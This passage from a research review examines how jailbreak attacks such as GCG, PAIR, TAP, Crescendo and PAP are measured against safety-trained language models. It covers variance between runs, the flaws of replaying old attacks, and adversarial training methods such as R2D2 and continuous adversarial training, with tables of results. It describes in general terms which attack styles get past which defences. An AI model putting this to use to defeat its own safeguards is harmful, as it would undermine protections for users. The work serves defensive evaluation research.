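Their third and fourth points are especially important for transfer, since safety training changes the very replies that the judge has to score.

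### The same test run twice

Repeating the same test can give a very different result. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an arena where an attacker faces a defence placed around a target model. Three thirty-round runs with the same attacker, minimal filter and target gave per-attempt attack success rates of 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. Someone who got the first result before a change to the model and the second after it would report a relative reduction of 100%, even if the change had done nothing.

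The three runs vary more than independent attempts usually would. Their average success rate is 13%, and thirty independent attempts at that rate would all fail only about 1.4% of the time. A likely reason is that the attempts within a run were linked, because the arena passed hints from earlier rounds to the attacker.

*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) found similar instability in another automated search. Across five random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), the search produced between 0 and 16 findings per configuration, and averages stabilized only after three or four seeds. Monteuuis and colleagues saw smaller differences, with a spread between seeds of at most 20 percentage points for most of their configurations. PAIR and TAP varied less than Best-of-N. They tested only ten goals, so each goal accounted for 10 percentage points. They advise averaging over at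 least three seeds.

Relative reductions are noisier than the ASRs they come from because they combine the errors of two measurements. With 50 goals before training and a different 50 after, a fall in ASR from 60% to 30% is a relative reduction of 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.69. Using the same goals both times usually narrows the interval. Still, a difference between 0.50 and 0.35 in a transfer matrix of this size would be very weak evidence of uneven protection.

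### Replaying old attacks

The easiest way to test a newly trained model is to replay attacks that worked on its predecessor. This tends to overstate protection, partly because of how the attacks were selected. The collection contains only attacks that worked, so the old model's attack success rate (ASR) on it is 100% by construction. But a prompt that worked once may work only half the time. Replaying a collection of such prompts on the old model would give an ASR of 50%, which would look like a 50% reduction without any training.

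The larger problem is that a replay can't adapt to the new model. Suppose ten approaches would have worked on a goal, the search stored the first one it found, and training blocked only that one. The replay fails, and the model appears safe on that goal. A fresh search would also fail with the first approach, but it could use the new model's replies to look for the other nine.

Work on defences more generally supports this concern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to each of 12 well-known defences fully or substantially broke all of them, and warns that fixed or low-budget attacks make robustness look easier to achieve than it is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same for prompt injection: defences with low attack success rates against fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% against adaptive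 ones. Several of these defences were filters or other additions to a model, so the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks may differ for safety training.

An adaptive test also differs from a held-out attack test because it shows whether an attacker can get around the new behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that both are necessary to distinguish a broad gain from the suppression of particular attacks. For a transfer matrix, this means running each held-out search afresh against the trained model rather than replaying the search's old prompts.

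### A fair test

A fair test needs two versions of one model that differ only in their safety training. The tester runs every search from scratch against both versions, with the same goals, attacker model, judge and query limit. The attacker must be the same because a more capable one could raise p by itself. Any filters should be off, or at least identical. In one ACEA run, a minimal filter had a 100% defence rate without blocking anything, because the target itself refused all thirty attacks.

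Each search should run with several seeds per version, and GAP should start each run with an empty memory. The judge that scores the final results should be a different model from the one that guides the search, and should run at temperature 0. People should check a sample of its verdicts for every search, before and after training. Schwinn and colleagues warn that some defences train a model to answer harmful requests with meaningless text, which may confuse judges even more.

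The test should also include plain requests, repeated as often as the search's budget allows. Without this baseline, a tester can't tell how much of a search's success comes from asking repeatedly. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B once each, it refused them all. When they sent each request 100 times, it gave at least one successful reply to 50% of them according to the language-model judge, and 42% according to an informal check by hand.

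Finally, the tester should record the query at which each search first succeeds on each goal, and plot the share of goals achieved against the number of queries. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such curves because a single ASR hides the effect of the budget. The curves also allow a better comparison than relative reduction. In the null model, training that cuts p from 0.10 to 0.03 stretches the curve horizontally by a fixed factor:

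log(1 − 0.10) ÷ log(1 − 0.03) ≈ 3.5

After training, a search that needed 20 queries to reach an ASR of 87.8% needs about 69, and reaching any other ASR also takes about 3.5 times as many queries as before. Unlike the relative reduction in ASR, this factor doesn't depend on the query limit. It also stays roughly the same when some goals are harder than others, if training cuts p by the same proportion for each goal.

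If the curves for PAIR, TAP and Crescendo all stretch by a factor of 3.5, protection is even, even if their relative reductions differ. If PAIR's curve stretches by a factor of 10 and Crescendo's by 1.5, the budget can't explain the difference. A curve may also level off at a lower ASR after training. Some goals have then become much harder or impossible for that search, and no single factor describes the change.

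## Do released models resist some searches better than others?

Outsiders can rarely run such a fair test, because developers seldom release both versions it requires. Instead, researchers run several searches against a finished model and compare the results. This can show that the model resists one search better than another, but not that safety training is the reason.

### Llama Scout under three searches

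In May 2026, researchers at Dreadnode reported a test of Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. Dreadnode sells red-teaming tools, and the case study also demonstrates its software. An AI agent chose and ran the attacks from a plain-language description of the task. It used Crescendo, GAP and TAP on 68 goals concerning harmful content and bias, making 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours. Each attack used one of five prompt settings, such as translation, encoding or no alteration.

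| Search | ASR | Trials per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 100% | 9.4 |
| GAP | 100% | 8.6 |
| TAP | 96% | 25.4 |

The researchers infer from the trial counts that Llama Scout is more resistant to tree search. They generally take a higher average number of trials to indicate stronger alignment against that kind of attack.

The success rates add little support. If they are shares of the 68 goals, TAP failed on three goals and the other searches on none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also report an overall attack success rate of 85%, and rates between 96% and 100% can't average to 85% over the same attacks. Perhaps the rates by search count a goal as a success if any of several attacks on it succeeded, while the 85% counts attacks individually. But a caption in the case study gives 85% as the result of a TAP run with five prompt settings, so it is also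 unclear which searches the figure covers.

The 85% ASR is probably too high in any case. It equals 573 findings divided by 674 attacks, but the software classed only 421 of those attacks as jailbreaks (401 full and 20 partial) and the other 253 as refusals. Exactly 421 of the findings were of medium severity or above, which suggests that the other 152, all of low severity, came from attacks the software had classed as refusals. Without them, the ASR would be 62%.

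The trial counts are also ambiguous. The three searches together average 43.4 trials per goal, which over 68 goals comes to about 2,950 trials, far fewer than the total of 7,727. If the figures are averages per attack, the overall average of 11.5 trials implies that TAP made up only 13% to 17% of the attacks. Running every search on every goal with every prompt setting would have taken 1,020 attacks, but there were only 674, so TAP may have faced a harder mix of goals and settings than Crescendo and GAP.

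Moonshot's model Kimi K2 served as both attacker and judge. If it overrated replies, it would have stopped searches too early and inflated the success rates. The researchers also didn't test a version of Llama Scout without safety training, so they couldn't tell how many trials TAP would have needed without that training.

### TAP needs more queries on other models too

Schwartz and colleagues compared TAP and GAP on three other models, using 50 goals per model. They ran GAP once with TAP's attacker, Vicuna-13B, and once with a much larger Mistral model. Each cell shows the ASR and the average number of queries.

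| Target | TAP | GAP, same attacker | GAP, larger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78%, 26.3 | 92%, 14.2 | 96%, 10.4 |
| Gemma-9B-v2 | 74%, 14.5 | 96%, 6.7 | 100%, 4.2 |
| Qwen-7B-v2.5 | 96%, 16.4 | 96%, 11.6 | 100%, 6.7 |
| Average | 82.7%, 19.07 | 94.7%, 10.83 | 98.7%, 7.11 |

TAP needed more queries than GAP against every target. The comparison is clearest on Qwen, where TAP used 41% more queries with the same attacker and the same success rate. Schwartz and colleagues attribute GAP's advantage to its shared memory. A less efficient search is a simpler explanation for TAP's extra queries than stronger alignment against tree search in all three models, which Dreadnode's rule would imply.

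This may not account for the whole gap on Llama Scout. TAP used about 3.0 times as many trials as GAP there, but only 1.4 to 2.2 times as many on these three models when the attacker was the same. Different settings could explain the rest. With their developers' settings, TAP can send up to 60 queries in its first three rounds and GAP only 35. A jailbreak that needs three rounds to find would then use more queries with TAP even if the shared memory didn't help. Dreadnode documents some of its software's defaults, including a limit of 15 iterations and a stop once the judge's score reaches 0.9, but the case study doesn't list its settings.

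Crescendo's 9.4 trials are even harder to compare with the others. If a trial is one message, 9.4 trials could make up one successful conversation, because Crescendo deliberately begins with messages that can't succeed. In TAP, every prompt asks for the harmful content, so 9.4 trials would usually include eight or nine failures.

### The attacker model can change the order

Fixing the number of queries removes one of these problems. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (October 2026), Tan, Hsu and colleagues ran PAIR and TAP against eight models. They gave each search ten queries for each of 100 goals and used the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker. A HarmBench classifier that took no part in the searches judged the results.

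| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 69% |
| GLM-4 9B | 67% | 78% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% |

TAP was ahead on every model, but by very different margins. The null model, in which every attempt has the same chance of success, provides a way to compare them. It implies that one TAP query was worth

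log(1 − TAP's ASR) ÷ log(1 − PAIR's ASR)

The figure comparing PAIR with TAP is 1.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.9 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance with 100 goals. The figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 is 8.0, but it rests on only two PAIR successes. These models therefore seem to differ in how well they resist PAIR relative to TAP, at least with this attacker.

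The pattern may not hold with another attacker. Tan and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5 7B test with Vicuna-13B in place of Mixtral. PAIR's ASR fell from 57% to 37%, and TAP's fell from 76% to 32%. PAIR's new lead of five percentage points could be chance, but the loss of TAP's 19-point lead probably isn't. The target and its safety training were the same in both tests, yet the Vicuna results alone would give no reason to think that Qwen2.5 resists PAIR better than TAP.

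TAP's lead over PAIR also depends on the score, and is much clearer in the number of successes than in the average usefulness of the replies. Tan and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, an evaluator that rates how useful a reply is for the harmful goal from 0 to 1. Across the five open models, the classifier gave TAP an average ASR of 72.6% and PAIR 58.8%, but their mean StrongREJECT scores were almost equal, at 0.725 and 0.716. On Claude Haiku 5.5, PAIR scored slightly higher than TAP (0.222 against 0.207) despite having far fewer successes.

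Raising TAP's budget from ten queries to 40 increased its ASR on Claude Haiku 5.5 only from 15% to 25%. The null model predicts 48% at 40 queries, so the goals probably differed greatly in difficulty. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compares several conversational searches at their original budgets and under a common limit of ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Crescendo's ASR changed comparatively little between the two budgets, while other methods depended much more on the extra search.

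### How the capability gap affects success

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied the attacker's influence more systematically. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 targets and four attacks: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP. PAP rewrites a request with persuasion techniques and doesn't learn from the target's replies. To stop attackers from refusing the task, the researchers first removed the safety training from 22 open models by fine-tuning them on harmful examples.

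They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Each score s between 0 and 1 becomes

logit(s) = log(s ÷ (1 − s))

and the capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. For each pair, they took the highest ASR that any of the attacks achieved. The median relationship across targets was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

An attacker as capable as its target has a gap of zero, which gives an attack success rate of 31%. An attacker that scores 0.60 would succeed on about 65% of goals against a target that scores 0.40, but only about 8% against one that scores 0.80. A curve for the Qwen2.5 targets also closely matched results on newer Gemini and OpenAI models that Panfilov and colleagues had left out of the fit.

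The median leaves out the early Llama models, which resisted attacks much better than their capability would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training is the reason. Llama 2 is known to refuse too much, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training, which may have protected it against the specific attacks in the study. General capability is therefore a useful predictor of resistance for most of these models, but information about their training is still needed.

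In the same data, the attacks had nearly equal budgets, with 25 queries per goal for PAIR, TAP and PAP and 24 for Crescendo. TAP had the highest success rate overall, and PAIR also beat Crescendo and PAP. But on the more robust targets, Crescendo and PAP did better. This could be because those models' training covered rewritten prompts better than conversations or persuasion. The evidence for that explanation is weak, since each pair had only 50 goals, and Crescendo and PAP ran on only some of the pairs and on none of the commercial models.

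The nearly equal budgets also put Crescendo at a disadvantage. Its 24 queries were split into three conversations of eight messages, so it had only three chances to lead up to the goal, while PAIR could have succeeded with any of its 25 prompts. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's much better results in its original study to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker. A stronger attacker would also help to explain Crescendo's 100% on Llama Scout, because Kimi K2 is probably more capable than any attacker Panfilov and colleagues used. If so, Crescendo's success depends heavily on the attacker, and a test with a weak one could make a model look well protected against conversations when it isn't.

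### Search and persuasion on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is the largest recent comparison. Franco ran TAP and PAP against three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. TAP could send up to 24 prompts per request, while PAP sent one. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed.

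| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| TAP, answered requests only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, answered requests only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5's attack success rate was 41% lower than Opus 4.8's under TAP and 86% lower under PAP, with the same attacker in both tests. TAP had 1.7 times as many successes against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and PAP had 18 times as many. If the models differed only in safety training, these results would clearly show that it protects unevenly.

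Franco argues that the three models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion, not to search. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the requests under the two attacks. Among the requests that the models did answer, TAP's success rates are similar across the models, while PAP's still differ by more than a factor of ten. But an empty reply also protects against an attack, and it could come from the model's training or from a filter around it. Leaving out empty replies helps locate the difference between the models, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 is as easy to attack with TAP as the others.

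Franco also tested Fable 5.1 some months later than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and with a newer attacker, which makes the comparison less reliable. Franco acknowledges this and argues that a better attacker should help all attacks roughly equally. The Qwen2.5 results cast doubt on this, since changing the attacker there lowered TAP's success rate by 44 percentage points and PAIR's by only 20. A better attacker might help PAP in particular, because PAP has to succeed with a single prompt, while TAP can make up for a poor prompt by trying others.

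On the same child safety requests, TAP's ASR fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, while PAP's rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. Changes in the attack setup, rather than in the target, could explain both shifts. PAP's rise could be due to the new attacker, and TAP's fall may be due to a change in the model that scored replies during the search. The judges later confirmed 94% of the successes the new scorer flagged on Fable 5.1, compared with 60% for the earlier scorer on Fable 5. The new scorer may have been stricter and missed more real successes, which the judges never saw.

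Franco also ran PAIR, though only on some categories and not on Fable 5.1. The PAIR results on Opus 4.8 show how much a judge can affect a comparison of searches. The scorer used during the attacks flagged about 49% of PAIR's requests as successes and about 16% of TAP's. After the five judges reviewed them, the rates were 7.7% and 8.5%. Without the review, Opus 4.8 would have appeared about three times as vulnerable to PAIR as to TAP. PAIR could send up to 96 prompts per request, four times as many as TAP, so it had more chances to produce a false positive.

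Incomplete coverage can also change which attack ranks as more successful. On Fable 5, PAIR had an ASR of 4.7% over the categories it covered, slightly below TAP's 5.0% over all categories. But in social harms, privacy and physical safety, where both attacks appear from the counts to have faced the same requests, PAIR succeeded 156 times, compared with 117 for TAP. The choice of requests matters a great deal because the three models' weaknesses differ so much by topic. Under TAP, for example, Opus 4.8 had an ASR of 11.4% on cybersecurity, compared with 0.6% for Fable 5 and 1.1% for Fable 5.1.

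Franco found that TAP's opening round, before it had refined any prompts, produced 52% of its successes on Fable 5 and 54% on Fable 5.1. At this stage TAP has only written a few alternative versions of the request, so it resembles PAP with several tries more than an adaptive search. A model's overall ASR under TAP therefore reflects how well it resists good opening prompts as well as prompts refined using feedback.

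### Four generations of Gemma

Comparing successive models from one developer can at least show whether robustness to different attacks rises and falls together. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models with an evolutionary search called MAP-Elites. The search fills a grid with attacks that differ in strategy, encoding and type of harm, and keeps the highest-scoring attack in each cell. ASR here is the share of attacks in the final grid that succeed. Mitra ran the search with three seeds per model and also sent each model 400 plain requests.

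| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Robustness got worse with Gemma 3 and better with Gemma 4. All three seeds for Gemma 3 gave higher jailbreak rates than any seed for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Mitra doesn't claim statistical significance, though, because a comparison of two models with three seeds each can't produce a p-value below 0.10.

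From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the attack success rate fell by similar proportions on two quite different tests, 64% for the search and 59% for plain requests. Both tests use a single message in most cases, so the results don't show how resistance changed in conversations. The improvement was very uneven by topic. Success on cybercrime goals fell from 83% to 2%, while success on misinformation goals fell only from 80% to 53%.

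Mitra also replayed the attacks developed on each model against the other three, and only 1.4% to 7.9% of them succeeded. Such replays can understate a model's vulnerability. Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation under a fresh search, at 33.7%, yet attacks developed on the other generations succeeded against it only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. Testing Gemma 3 only with old Gemma 2 attacks would have missed the regression.

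An earlier version of Mitra's study counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. This made the replays look 6 to 16 times as successful as in the corrected results, and the fresh attacks two to three times. The four models ranked in the same order under both definitions. The corrected results still depend on a small judge model. Mitra used a larger model to recheck 46 replies that the small one had judged harmful, and it confirmed only 34 of those verdicts.

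Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training, but also lists changes in training data and training method as possible causes. The four models also differ in size, from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters.

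## What happens when a model is trained against one attack?

Training a model against one attack and then testing it with others gives better evidence than comparing finished models. The best-known example is R2D2, a training method that Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench in 2024. They used R2D2 to train a model against GCG, the gradient-based suffix attack, and then tested the model with GCG and a wide range of other attacks, including PAIR and TAP.

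### Keeping a pool of attacks

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) needs a supply of attacks that work on the current version of a changing model. GCG is too slow to produce them from scratch, since a single attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks and goes on improving them as the model trains. Each entry pairs a prompt x, made up of a harmful request and its suffix, with a target string t, the compliant opening that GCG tries to produce. A training step works as follows:

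1. R2D2 draws eight entries from the pool at random.
2. It runs five GCG steps on each of them against the current model.
3. It computes three losses and updates the model's weights to reduce their sum.

After every 50 training steps, R2D2 also resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The three losses are

away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

toward = −log p(refusal | x)

instruction tuning = −log p(answer | ordinary prompt)

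The away loss directly opposes GCG, because it falls as the compliant opening becomes less likely. The toward loss falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. The instruction-tuning loss is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, which R2D2 computes on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful.

The published run had 500 training steps and took 16 hours on eight A100s. It made 500 × 8 × 5 = 20,000 GCG updates, about as many as 40 complete GCG attacks of 500 steps each.

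### What R2D2 blocked

Mazeika and colleagues compared the R2D2 model with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model, Mistral 7B. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for both models and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours, which are harmful requests that need no accompanying text. AutoDAN evolves human-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. Stochastic Few-Shot has an attacker model write new prompts, using earlier ones that came close to working as examples.

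| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 | Relative reduction | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 34.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 83.4% | 5.2% | 0.94 | 0.1% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% | 0.89 | 0.5% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 77.0% | 47.0% | 0.39 | 2.5% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 31.1% | 20.7% | 0.33 | 0.7% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 0.18 | 7.5% |
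| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 0.08 | 5.5% |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely but barely affected TAP, which succeeded on 13 fewer of 200 goals, a difference that could be chance. The protection carried over to four other suffix attacks, which succeeded about 80% of the time on Zephyr but at most 0.1% of the time on R2D2. The success rate of GCG suffixes optimised on other models also fell, from 78.6% to 0.0%, so R2D2 did more than make its own gradients useless to an attacker.

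Broadly, R2D2 blocked attacks that use fixed templates but not those that adaptively rewrite their prompts. It had not simply learned to refuse gibberish like GCG's suffixes, which usually have no natural meaning, because it also blocked most human-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN prompts, which are readable text.

But adaptation to the target can't explain the whole difference. Mazeika and colleagues also tested R2D2 and Zephyr with prompts that TAP had developed against GPT-4. Although these prompts had not been adapted to R2D2, they succeeded 66.8% of the time on it, compared with 88.4% on Zephyr. PAP doesn't use the target's replies either, and its relative reduction was only 0.33. In PAIR, TAP and PAP, an attacker model rewrites the request, whereas GCG and the human-written templates leave its wording intact. Whether the request is reworded may matter more than adaptation.

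The ASRs in the table don't all use the same unit. HarmBench averages over every prompt an attack produces for a goal, so the figures for PAP and human-written jailbreaks are per-attempt rates. PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN appear to contribute one final prompt per goal, chosen after a search. The split remains when we compare attacks that use the same unit. The ASR is 0.94 for human-written jailbreaks compared with 0.33 for PAP, and 0.89 for AutoDAN compared with 0.18 for PAIR.

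R2D2 was weaker on HarmBench's 100 contextual behaviours, in which the request refers to an accompanying passage of text. Plain requests for these behaviours succeeded 48% of the time, and even GCG succeeded 21% of the time. PAIR reached 67% and TAP 78%.

### The opposite weakness in Llama 2

Llama 2 7B Chat's safety training included several rounds of attacks written by people. The model resisted PAIR and TAP far better than R2D2 did, but GCG succeeded against it on 34.5% of goals.

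This reversal suggests that what a model trains on affects which attacks it resists. Both models faced the same attacks on the same goals with the same judge, so if TAP were simply a stronger attack than GCG, it would have done better on both. The reversal isn't proof, because the models also differ in their base model and the rest of their training, and the table has no version of Llama 2 Chat without safety training from which to calculate relative reductions.

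### Zephyr is not a true "before"

The relative reductions for R2D2 have a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from the Mistral 7B base model, which Zephyr was also built on, and not from Zephyr itself. Zephyr's developers had trained it to be helpful but had not trained it to avoid harmful answers. It complied with 83% of plain harmful requests, so TAP (83%) did no better than simply asking, and PAIR (70%) did worse. The reductions therefore combine the effects of adversarial training and of learning to refuse at all. Ordinary refusal training might have blocked many of the plain requests and human-written jailbreaks without training against GCG.

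In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison by applying R2D2 to Llama 2 7B Chat, which already had safety training. GCG's ASR fell from 16.8% to 0.7%, a relative reduction of 0.96, and PAIR's fell from 17.7% to 6.5%, a reduction of 0.63. R2D2 again protected more against GCG, the attack used in training, but the gap between the two reductions was 0.33 instead of 0.82. These figures depend on an automated judge. After reading some replies themselves, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the successes it flagged were false positives.

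### Later tests of R2D2

A retest of the released R2D2 model gave a very different result. *MixAT* (2025), which also presents a training method of that name, tested several defences on 40 HarmBench requests and 40 of the harmful requests in XSTest, counting each goal once.

| Attack | HarmBench: Zephyr | HarmBench: R2D2 | XSTest: Zephyr | XSTest: R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 97.5% | 7.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
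| TAP | 85.0% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 62.5% |
| PAP | 87.5% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

R2D2 seemed to resist PAIR and TAP well on the HarmBench requests, with relative reductions of 0.92 and 0.82. On the XSTest requests, the reductions were only 0.03 and 0.22, close to those in the original study. Human-written jailbreaks rarely succeeded in the original table, but they succeeded on 45% of the HarmBench goals in the retest. Much of that increase is probably due to measuring success per goal rather than per attempt.

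*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reason for the difference between the two request sets. R2D2 overfits to the grammar of HarmBench's requests and often refuses harmless ones. A model that refuses anything phrased in a certain way will look robust to attacks on requests phrased that way. Earlier tests missed the problem because they measured usefulness without the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, while the safety tests used it. In *MixAT*, R2D2 complied with only 30% of 40 simple harmless requests phrased like HarmBench's, while Zephyr complied with all of them.

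This doesn't explain why PAIR succeeded on 57.5% of HarmBench goals in the original study but only 7.5% in the retest. Different attack settings are a likely cause. The retest's TAP search may also have been weak. A fresh search against R2D2 succeeded on only 15% of the goals, while prompts that TAP had developed against the undefended Zephyr succeeded on 25% when replayed on R2D2.

### Training against persuasion

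If training against GCG leaves a model open to rewriting, training against rewritten requests might leave it open to GCG. *MixAT* tests this by training four models only on PAP's persuasive rewrites. Each cell gives the ASR before and after that training.

| Model | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 87.5% → 2.5% | 85.0% → 5.0% | 97.5% → 15.0% | 85.0% → 55.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.0% → 2.5% | 47.5% → 15.0% | 67.5% → 22.5% | 47.5% → 52.5% |
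| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.5% → 10.0% | 75.0% → 27.5% | 82.5% → 50.0% | 70.0% → 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.0% → 35.0% | 87.5% → 80.0% | 97.5% → 92.5% | 70.0% → 80.0% |

On the three smaller models, much of the protection against PAP carried over to TAP and PAIR. Almost none carried over to GCG, except on Zephyr, which started with little safety training. This is the reverse of the original R2D2 result. On the largest model, protection was weak against every attack, even PAP. GCG's success rose slightly on two of the models, but with only 40 goals, this may be chance.

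### Attacking the model's internal numbers

Much of R2D2's computation goes into searching for tokens. Continuous adversarial training avoids that search by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts tokens into for the rest of the network to process. The attack adds a small perturbation to each embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent to make a harmful answer more likely. The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so a user couldn't send them, but the model can still train against them.

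Xhonneux and colleagues introduced this method for chat models and called it CAT. Its attack takes ten gradient steps. By their count, one R2D2 attack takes about 128 times as much computation, and a full R2D2 training run takes 299 times as much.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the loss for CAT as

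loss = −α × log(p(refusal | e + δ) ÷ p(harmful answer | e + δ)) − log p(answer | ordinary prompt)

Here e stands for the embeddings of a harmful request, and α sets the weight of safety relative to usefulness. The perturbation δ makes the harmful answer as likely as possible while moving each token's embedding by a distance of at most ε. The first term serves the same purpose as R2D2's "away" and "toward" losses, and the second is the same as its instruction-tuning loss.

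Latent adversarial training, or LAT, applies the perturbations deeper in the network. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, at four layers spread through the model. They expected this to work better than changing the input because later layers represent more abstract features. Their perturbations pushed the model towards a specific harmful answer, whereas earlier versions of LAT only pushed it away from the correct one.

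### Why imaginary inputs might help against real ones

It isn't obvious that resisting impossible embeddings should help a model resist real prompts. Fu and Wang studied the question in a much simpler system, a linear transformer that reads N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker can alter the last M examples, each by at most ρ, as a stand-in for a jailbreak suffix. After training with embedding perturbations of radius ε, the expected error under attack is at most of the order of

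(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ ÷ (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given embedding matrix, a larger ε makes this bound smaller, so training against perturbed embeddings can provably limit the damage from altered inputs.

The result is only an upper bound on the error, so a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Fu and Wang also prove this result for a simplified version of the training problem. More importantly for transfer, the theory covers only suffix-like attacks, so it gives no reason to expect protection against a search that rewrites the whole request.

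The bound did suggest an improvement. Very large singular values increase the numerator and very small ones reduce the denominator, so Fu and Wang added a penalty to the loss:

β × Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the average singular value and β sets the strength of the penalty. They call the resulting method ER-CAT.

### PAIR does no better than GCG in one test

Fu and Wang trained six open models with CAT and with ER-CAT, then attacked them on 100 harmful requests using four suffix attacks, a human-written jailbreak called DeepInception, and PAIR. They sent each final prompt to the model five times and averaged the ASR over all replies, so it is a per-attempt rate. The table shows the effect of CAT on GCG and PAIR, with relative reductions in brackets. The last column shows how often a judge model chose the model's answers to ordinary instructions over those of an older reference model, adjusted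 for length.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% (0.85) | 64.4% → 7.8% (0.88) | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% (0.90) | 56.0% → 12.2% (0.78) | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% (0.42) | 24.2% → 13.4% (0.45) | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% (0.70) | 41.8% → 5.0% (0.88) | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% (0.71) | 46.2% → 15.2% (0.67) | 91.1% → 77.1% |
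| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% (0.57) | 21.0% → 4.4% (0.79) | 64.0% → 41.8% |

CAT protected about equally against GCG and PAIR, with average relative reductions of 0.69 and 0.74. It did best against DeepInception, at 0.93. The weakest results were for suffix attacks on Llama 2, where BEAST's ASR hardly changed (18.2% to 17.2%) and GCQ's rose from 5.6% to 8.0%.

### Other tests still find a gap

Two other studies tested CAT with GCG and PAIR and found that it protected less well against PAIR. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) used 100 goals per model, while *MixAT* used 40 and also included TAP. Both report ASRs per goal.

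| Study and model | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 39% → 4% (0.90) | 30% → 13% (0.57) | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B | 92% → 9% (0.90) | 45% → 14% (0.69) | Not tested |
| *MixAT*, Zephyr 7B | 85.0% → 5.0% (0.94) | 97.5% → 42.5% (0.56) | 85.0% → 42.5% (0.50) |
| *MixAT*, Llama 3 8B | 47.5% → 7.5% (0.84) | 67.5% → 70.0% (−0.04) | 47.5% → 47.5% (0.00) |
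| *MixAT*, Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% → 5.0% (0.93) | 82.5% → 72.5% (0.12) | 75.0% → 62.5% (0.17) |
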